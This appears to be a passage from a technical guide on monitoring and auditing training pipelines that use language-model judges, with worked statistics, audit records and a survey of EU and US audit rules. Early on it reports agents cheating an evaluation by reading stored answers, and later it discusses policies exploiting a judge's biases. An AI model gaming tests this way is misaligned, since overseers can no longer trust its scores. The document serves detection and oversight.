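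Automatic checks caught sudden failures in Wahi's system, which keeps a change only if it passes a set of mechanical checks and doesn't lower the pass rate. After three failed tries, the system restores the last working version. In about 50 iterations, the automatic checks stopped 13 changes. Six of these had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, even though a language-model reviewer had approved them.

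A suspiciously good result should also lead to a check. In early runs, agents with file access scored 100% on 47 contract cases by reading stored answers, compared with 68.1% without that access. One case had a faulty reference answer that no honest agent would give, and the agents' success on it exposed the cheating. Wahi now includes such cases on purpose.

A written rule for a training pipeline should therefore contain:

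- at least one measure of quality that doesn't come from the training judge;
- the limit for each measure, along with its sample size, prompts and settings;
- the action that follows each failure, with a missing result counting as a failure;
- the name of a person who can stop the round.

That person should be able to stop it even if every measurement is within its limit, for instance because testers say the model feels slightly off, as some did before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. But the same person shouldn't be able to waive a failed limit. The team can change a limit between rounds, but only in writing and before seeing the results the new limit will apply to.

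### One round through the rule

Suppose a team trains an assistant for household questions, with 10,000 pairs per round. Round 3 has finished. Its policy has written the answers for round 4, and the judge has scored them. Before round 3 began, the team agreed on these limits:

| Check | Limit | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts the program cannot read | At most 0.5% | Fix the program and judge again |
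| Anchor set | No alarm | Wait, and score the new answers with the old judge |
| Judge's excess for longer answers, 400 human-labelled pairs | At most 5 points | Label 400 more; if the combined excess is still above 5, relabel before training |
| Median length on 500 held-out prompts | 160–250 words (original model: 200) | Restore the round 2 weights and relabel |
| Corrected win rate against the original model, 400 other human comparisons | At most 3 points below round 2 | Restore the round 2 weights and relabel |

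The program failed to read 0.1% of verdicts, and the anchors triggered no alarm. The median answer grew to 236 words, which is within the limit. The judge's win rate for the policy rose from 64% to 71%, but the corrected rate rose only from 60% to 61%. This result also passes, although it suggests that most of the apparent gain is bias.

In the human sample, the judge chose the longer answer in 236 of 400 pairs and people chose it in 204, an excess of 8 points. The two disagreed on 88 pairs, so the 95% interval for the excess is about 3.5 to 12.5 points. The team labels another 400 pairs and finds an excess of 7 points. The combined excess is 7.5 points, which fails the check.

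The problem is in the labels for round 4, and the policy is still within its limits, so the team keeps the round 3 weights. It subtracts a length penalty from the judge's scores, set so that the judge picks longer answers as often as people did in the 800 pairs. The team can no longer use those pairs to test the judge, so people label a third set of 400. On this set, the judge picks the longer answer 1 percentage point more often than people do. The named person has no further objection, and round 4 starts with the relabelled pairs. The check took 60 hours of human work, with each of the 1,200 pairs rated once at three minutes per rating.

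If the median length had been 262 words, the team would have restored the round 2 weights and relabelled the pairs that trained round 3.

### What false stops cost

Every limit will sometimes stop a sound round. With 400 pairs and 22% disagreement, a judge with no length bias has about a 1.7% chance of showing an excess above 5 points. The risk of a false alarm accumulates across checks and rounds. If five independent checks each had a 2% chance of a false alarm per round, a sound ten-round run would have a 64% chance of at least one.

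The second sample in the team's rule prevents most false alarms. An unbiased judge's combined excess would be above 5 points less than once in 700 rounds, while a judge with a true excess of 10 points would still fail about 98% of the time. The extra 400 labels take 20 hours, but the team needs them only when the first sample looks bad.

Some false stops come from errors in the pipeline rather than from chance. In one of Wahi's systems, new instructions changed the format of the agent's answers from a single record to a list. The answers were correct, but the scoring program crashed on lists, which could produce a score of zero and an immediate rollback. Two of the 13 stops probably happened because the optimizing model's instructions allowed three new examples per change, while the automatic check allowed only one. Keeping the limits in one file that every part of the pipeline reads would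 prevent that mismatch.

The right strictness depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a false stop costs the team 3 days, and training on through real drift costs 30 days of later repair. Stopping is then the cheaper choice whenever the probability of drift, P, satisfies

30 · P > 3 · (1 − P)

which means any probability above about 9%. A team that can restore its weights in an hour should stop even more readily. One with a long and expensive run has reason to pay for a larger sample before deciding.

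With a small sample, a team is likely to stop after a good round or continue after a bad one. Qian calculates that a blind test with about 20 pairs can reliably detect only a preference of 85% or more, and that detecting a 70% preference takes about 60 pairs. With 20 pairs, a team that continues only if people clearly prefer the new policy would stop after most good rounds, and one that stops only if people clearly prefer the old policy would continue after most bad ones.

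## Auditing a training pipeline from outside

The household-assistant team could repair its fourth round because it had kept the answers, labels and weights from earlier rounds. An outside auditor depends on the same records to work out which model wrote each round's answers, which judge scored them, what data the training used and who decided to continue.

### Records of each round

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
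|---|---|
| Judge versions, prompts, settings and raw verdicts | Rerun old judgments and look for changes in the judge |
| Origin of every dataset, including recycled outputs | Trace a habit to the model or round that introduced it |
| Starting weights and reference model for each round | Work out whether later rounds could build on earlier drift |
| Random samples of each round's outputs and labels | Have people judge old and new answers by the same standard |
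| Human labels, rater instructions and number of raters per item | Check whether the raters changed |
| Dated alarms, limits and decisions | Check whether the team set its limits in advance and kept to them |

The starting weights and the reference model need separate entries because a pipeline can reset one without the other.

The list of judges should include components that aren't called judges, such as safety filters and tools that rank retrieved documents, because they also decide which text gets through. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "hidden judge problem" and found that none of the 49 studies it reviewed had audited such a component. In a training pipeline, a filter that drops answers before judging can introduce a bias that doesn't appear in the judge's log, so the auditor also needs a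 sample of the discarded answers.

The auditor also has to check that the records match the actual training. Every judge-labelled pair in the training set should have an entry in the judge's log, with the same two answers and the same winner. If 2% of the pairs have no matching entry, the chance that a random sample of 150 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%.

Rerunning the judge is a less exact check, because even an unchanged judge gives some different verdicts the second time. A small mismatch would therefore not be evidence of tampering.

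A developer can send the auditor a cryptographic hash of each round's files as soon as the round ends. The hash reveals nothing useful about the data, but the auditor can use it later to check that the files haven't changed. The hash can't show whether the files were accurate to begin with.

### What each level of access allows

With public access, an auditor can give the same prompts to successive released versions of a model, count words and formatting, and pay people to compare the answers. These tests can show that the model's behaviour changed, but seldom why. Two released versions may be many training rounds apart, and a new system prompt can change behaviour without any training. Jiang and colleagues could trace Tulu 3's phrase "I hope it is correct" to its fine-tuning examples because the developers had published the data.

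An auditor with access to the judge and the saved checkpoints can run much stronger tests. They can measure the judge's biases on matched pairs, then have every checkpoint answer the same prompts to see whether the policy moved toward what the judge overrates. People can compare those answers too, even if the developer never collected human labels. Collecting labels afterward has one advantage over collecting them round by round, because the same raters can judge every round under the same instructions.

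An outside auditor has only the developer's word that a particular judge and prompt produced the training labels. The auditor also can't tell from the checkpoints which answers a filter removed or whether the developer mixed in data from an older model. A habit in the trained model may therefore match the judge's bias but have another source.

With full records, the auditor can trace a habit from the outputs back to the labels and the data. If the developer also provides the training code and enough computing power, the auditor can repeat a training round with corrected labels and see whether the habit still appears. This is the most direct test of cause, though it may cost too much for a large model. Full records also let the auditor examine decisions, which testing the model cannot reveal.

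### A four-round record

Suppose a developer gives an auditor the following summary (the numbers are illustrative). In each round, people and the training judge compared the new policy's answers with the original model's on 1,100 randomly chosen prompts. The judge also rescored an anchor set of 500 old pairs.

| Round | Judge's win rate for the new policy | Agreement with people on anchors | Agreement with people on fresh pairs (95% interval) |
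|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 80% | 79% (±2.4 points) |
| 2 | 61% | 80% | 77% (±2.5 points) |
| 3 | 69% | 80% | 72% (±2.7 points) |
| 4 | 76% | 80% | 66% (±2.8 points) |

The auditor can conclude that agreement on new answers fell by 13 points in total, with an interval from about 9 to 17. The two-point drop between rounds 1 and 2 could easily be chance, but the seven-point drop between rounds 1 and 3 is unlikely to be. If the round 3 labels were ready before round 4 began, the team continued after its own sample had shown a decline. The auditor can report that as a failure of control without knowing what caused the decline.

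Because the judge's agreement on the anchors has stayed at 80%, the most likely explanations, as in the earlier diagnosis, are that the policy is exploiting the judge's errors or that its answers have become harder to judge. But the judge's individual verdicts could still have changed. It could have corrected 30 old mistakes and made 30 new ones, so the auditor should ask for the verdict on each anchor.

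The summary doesn't show whether the policy improved. Let *a* be the share of pairs on which the judge chose the new policy and people chose the original, and *b* the share with the opposite disagreement. Then

people's win rate = judge's win rate − a + b

In round 4, *a* + *b* is 34%, and *b* can't exceed 24% because the judge chose the original model in 24% of pairs. So people's win rate for the new policy could be anywhere from 42% to 90%, before allowing for sampling error. The same reasoning gives 33% to 75% for round 1. The table is equally consistent with a large improvement and a large decline between the two rounds.

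Comparing the judge's individual labels with people's can help show whether the policy improved or the judge became biased. Suppose that, taking people's choices as correct, the judge wrongly favoured the new policy on 126 pairs and the original on 105 in round 1. In round 4 the counts are 319 and 55. The new policy's win rate according to people is then about 52% in both rounds, with an interval of ±3 points, and the 22-point rise in its win rate according to the judge is all bias. If the 374 disagreements in round 4 had instead split evenly, the win rate according to people would be 76%. The policy would have improved a great deal, and the judge would have become less reliable without favouring either side.

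Even a lopsided split leaves other explanations, because it takes the human labels at face value.

| Possible explanation | Record that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Raters received new instructions or worked less carefully | Dated instructions, and new ratings of anchors mixed into their work |
| The team used fewer raters per pair | The separate ratings behind each label |
| The prompts changed | The source of each round's prompts, and agreement on prompts of the same type |
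| The two answers became closer in quality | Agreement among raters who judged the same pair |
| The judge changed only on newer kinds of answer | Saved judge versions, rerun on the round 4 pairs |

Switching from three raters to one, as in the earlier example, would account for more than half of the fall here.

If none of these explains the drop, the auditor can look for the feature that the judge is overrating. The auditor may find in the stored answers, for instance, that most of the 319 undeserved wins went to answers with a long closing summary. To test that explanation, the auditor can remove the summaries and have the judge compare the pairs again.

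### What the law requires

None of the rules and pledges below mentions preference data labelled by automated judges. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because its general provisions on training data for high-risk systems are broad enough to cover it.

Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for future operations. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. A recital also presents monitoring after release as a key way to deal with risks from systems that keep learning.

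These duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026, moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and the second to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

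Article 15 would rarely apply to the feedback in the pipelines described so far, because they run their rounds before release. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. Article 15 would apply much more clearly to a company that retrains a live hiring tool on the tool's own judged outputs.

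Despite the exclusion, a provider must still explain how it built any high-risk system it sells. Article 10 covers the labelling of training data and requires a check for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where outputs influence later inputs. Annex IV requires the provider to document labelling procedures where relevant. An auditor could reasonably argue that a judge's preferences are labels under these provisions, but a mild preference for long answers would probably not count as one of the listed biases.

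Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary has a section on synthetic data, and answers that a model wrote for training belong there. It is less clear whether a judge's verdict that one answer is better than another does too. Even a provider that names its judge does not have to publish the judge's prompt or how often the judge agrees with people.

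Illinois has gone further than any other US state on audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the state's new law requires annual independent audits, unlike California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations, including those for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

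The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer can require on-site review and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe the information the auditor reviewed. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The Illinois audit tests compliance with the law's section on catastrophic risk, which covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, such as when a model helps with weapons or evades control. A model that grows more flattering each training round would not normally fall under that section. An auditor might still obtain preference data if the developer's safety framework relied on the training judge, because the data would then bear on compliance. The law sets retention periods for the audit report and for redacted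 information, but not for training labels.

California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require audits. AB 1405, signed in September 2026, creates a public registry and, from January 2029, bars unregistered people from conducting covered AI audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses controls that a developer needs to comply with state law, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. Auditors can't assess their own earlier work, and they must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The retention rule would preserve preference data only if the auditor had collected it as evidence.

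The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought some of the work forward. The state must complete key parts of the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order also asked experts to consider stronger measures, including a requirement that frontier companies have independent verifiers on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The Governor of California's 18 November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), covered the next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

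Some laboratories have voluntarily promised something similar. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The news agency ANI reported both pledges in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators inside a laboratory could in principle examine every round, but the reported pledges don't specify access to judge logs or preference data. Evaluators who can only test finished models can do little more than auditors with public access.

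### A specific standard for medical judges

MedJUDGE, a framework proposed in Li and colleagues' healthcare review, is much more specific than these laws but has no legal force. It groups uses of a judge by their risk to patients, with research tools in the lowest tier and systems that directly inform care in the highest.

The review's findings show why a standard is needed. Of the 49 studies, 13 used no human experts to validate the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only 13 studies tested for any bias, one of them for length bias, and none checked whether the judge's performance stayed stable over time. About 40% didn't report their prompt templates, so an auditor could not rerun their judges.

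MedJUDGE requires three bias tests for every judge:

- changing the order of the content must change scores by less than 5%;
- changing the scoring scale must change them by less than 5% after conversion to a common scale;
- among answers of controlled quality, the correlation between score and length must be below 0.2.

In the highest tier, an outside auditor must also review the methods used to test for bias. The institution adds experts until one more changes the measure of agreement by less than about 0.05, with no fixed minimum number.

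The researchers describe the bias limits as starting points that still need validation. The length limit looks too loose for a training judge. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, a correlation *r* means that the longer of two randomly chosen answers gets the higher score with probability

½ + arcsin(r)/π

At r = 0.2, that is about 56%. If people had no preference for length on those answers, a judge just inside the limit would choose the longer one about six points more often than they would, and repeated rounds of training could widen that gap. A hospital that uses the judge only to grade finished notes doesn't face that risk.

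MedJUDGE also recommends using judges from different model families, and calculates how much a panel reduces errors. If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 6.1% of the time. (The paper gives 5.7%, which leaves out the cases in which all three are wrong.) If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, which the researchers assume for judges from one family, the majority is wrong 11.4% of the time. An auditor who is told that a panel labelled the data should therefore ask for each judge's verdicts and estimate the correlation from them.

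For monitoring, MedJUDGE recommends locking the judge's version, keeping audit logs and regularly running "sentinel" cases with known answers. A deviation of more than 5% from the baseline triggers an alert. Sentinel cases work like an anchor set, so they would not have triggered an alert in the four-round record above.

MedJUDGE's other safeguard is to track how often clinicians override the judge, with a formal review if the rate passes a limit such as 15%. In a hospital, clinicians see the judge's mistakes in the course of their work. A training pipeline in which nobody reads the labels would have an override rate of zero, however many mistakes the judge made. An auditor adapting MedJUDGE for training would instead have to get people to label a fresh sample and measure how often they disagree with the judge.
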